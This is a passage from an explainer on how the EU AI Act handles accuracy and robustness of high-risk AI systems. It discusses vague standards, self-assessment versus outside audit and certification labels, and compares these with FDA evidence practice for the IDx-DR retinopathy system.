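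AESIA also acknowledges that the guarantees from a local test apply only to the reports in the sample. It therefore recommends making local testing as extensive as possible, which should mean testing more reports and not just more versions of each. The guide also recommends checking *relevance*, meaning which inputs most influence the output, to confirm that a system is accurate for the right reasons. That check would be more likely to expose the dependence on "insurance".

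### Is the duty too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues think general standards will leave suppliers too much to interpret and too much room for arbitrary choices. Two suppliers of retinopathy software could both claim an appropriate level of robustness, one after adding blur to its test images and the other after a trial in twelve villages. The Commission recognised in its request to the standards bodies that different uses and sectors may need their own specifications, but the standards now planned are still meant to cover all of them. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, for example, describes the accuracy draft as "not specific to any particular sector".

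They propose several layers instead. General standards would define shared principles and terms. Standards for each domain would identify its risks and help suppliers choose suitable tests. A repository would hold benchmarks and results from regulatory sandboxes, where suppliers try out systems under an authority's supervision. People could update the repository more quickly than a standard. Suppliers could also propose new methods and describe what had gone wrong.

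One reply is that the vagueness is partly deliberate. No single number could suit both a retinal classifier and software that ranks job applicants, and a threshold written into law in 2024 would soon be out of date. Tamponi and colleagues mostly accept this, since their complaint is about missing detail below the level of the law. A harder problem for them is that standards bodies that missed two deadlines for general standards may take even longer to write separate ones for uses such as retinal imaging and credit scoring. The drafts on computer vision suggest a compromise, which is to write standards for each type of task, since this needs fewer documents than writing them for each sector.

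The repository could start sooner, but suppliers would have an incentive to fill it with tests that their products pass. Someone independent would have to decide what goes in, and clinics and patients should be able to add failures they encounter.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a proposal, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. For example, Article 9 requires suppliers to reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and a system that meets this and the Act's other requirements can pass as "trustworthy". After reviewing research on trust and AI in the public sector, Laux and colleagues call this idea of trust simplistic and warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy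 the systems are.

Acceptable risk differs from justified trust. The hospital group that accepted up to seven serious harms a year from missed pneumonia had decided what risk was acceptable to *it*. A patient at a rural site with twice the average miss rate might disagree, and would have good reason to trust the software less than a patient at the main hospital does. Justified trust also depends on what one is trusting the product to do, whereas acceptability is a yes-or-no decision about the whole product.

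A defender of the Act could answer that a regulator must decide yes or no, and that experts can at least estimate risks, whereas nobody can legislate for trust. This is a good defence of the rules, but the Act would require exactly the same tests if it called compliant systems "acceptably safe" instead of "trustworthy". Buyers would then be less likely to read too much into the CE marking, which shows that a product has been through the required assessment.

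### Who vouches for the number?

For most Annex III areas, including recruitment and credit, the supplier assesses its own system and no outsider checks the result before sale. For biometric systems, Article 43 allows self-assessment only if the supplier has applied harmonised standards, or similar specifications from the Commission, in full. Otherwise the supplier needs a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. New standards could therefore reduce outside checking of biometric systems.

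Self-assessment can produce a misleading pass even if nobody falsifies anything. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 82% has about a 26% chance of meeting an 85% criterion by luck in a test on 100 patients with the disease. If the supplier runs five such tests on different patients, the chance of at least one pass is about 78%. The supplier can find reasons to discard the other four (a poorly trained photographer, a mislabelled batch) and may believe them. An auditor who sees all five results will draw a different conclusion from one who receives only the best.

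The supplier usually pays the outside auditor and may be able to choose among several, so a strict auditor can lose business. An auditor who only reads documents also has to trust the supplier's measurements. The strongest arrangement would be for the auditor to test the classifier on photographs the supplier has never seen, but somebody has to collect and label them.

Buyers should also check what a certificate covers. Portail Qualité lists two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 for the bodies that audit and certify them. This kind of certificate means that an outsider has examined how a company manages its AI, not that they have measured a model. In the survey on certification labels, labels raised people's trust in AI systems, so a supplier that prints "certified" next to "92% robust" may lead people to trust a figure that no auditor has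 checked.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators have more experience with such evidence. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, where the practices' own staff took the photographs. The researchers had set targets beforehand: 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the system clears. The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and the photographs were good enough for a result in 96.1% of cases.

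The trial provides most of the information missing from the supplier's "92% robust" claim. It has a named target, realistic conditions, a criterion fixed beforehand and a count of unusable images. It isn't conclusive, because the true sensitivity could have been below 85% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%).

The FDA also dealt with robustness by limiting the conditions of use. It authorised the system for one model of camera, so the manufacturer didn't have to show that it worked with others. A clinic with a different camera couldn't rely on the trial, however good the results. Article 15 covers many products, so it can't be this specific. But in Europe the eye classifier would also have to comply with medical device law, which generally requires a notified body to assess this kind of diagnostic software.

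The FDA also has a procedure for updates. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the plan could allow it to add a second camera once a test on new patients shows a sensitivity of at least 85%. A change outside the plan may still need a new application, and the plan doesn't help when conditions at a clinic change in ways the manufacturer didn't foresee.
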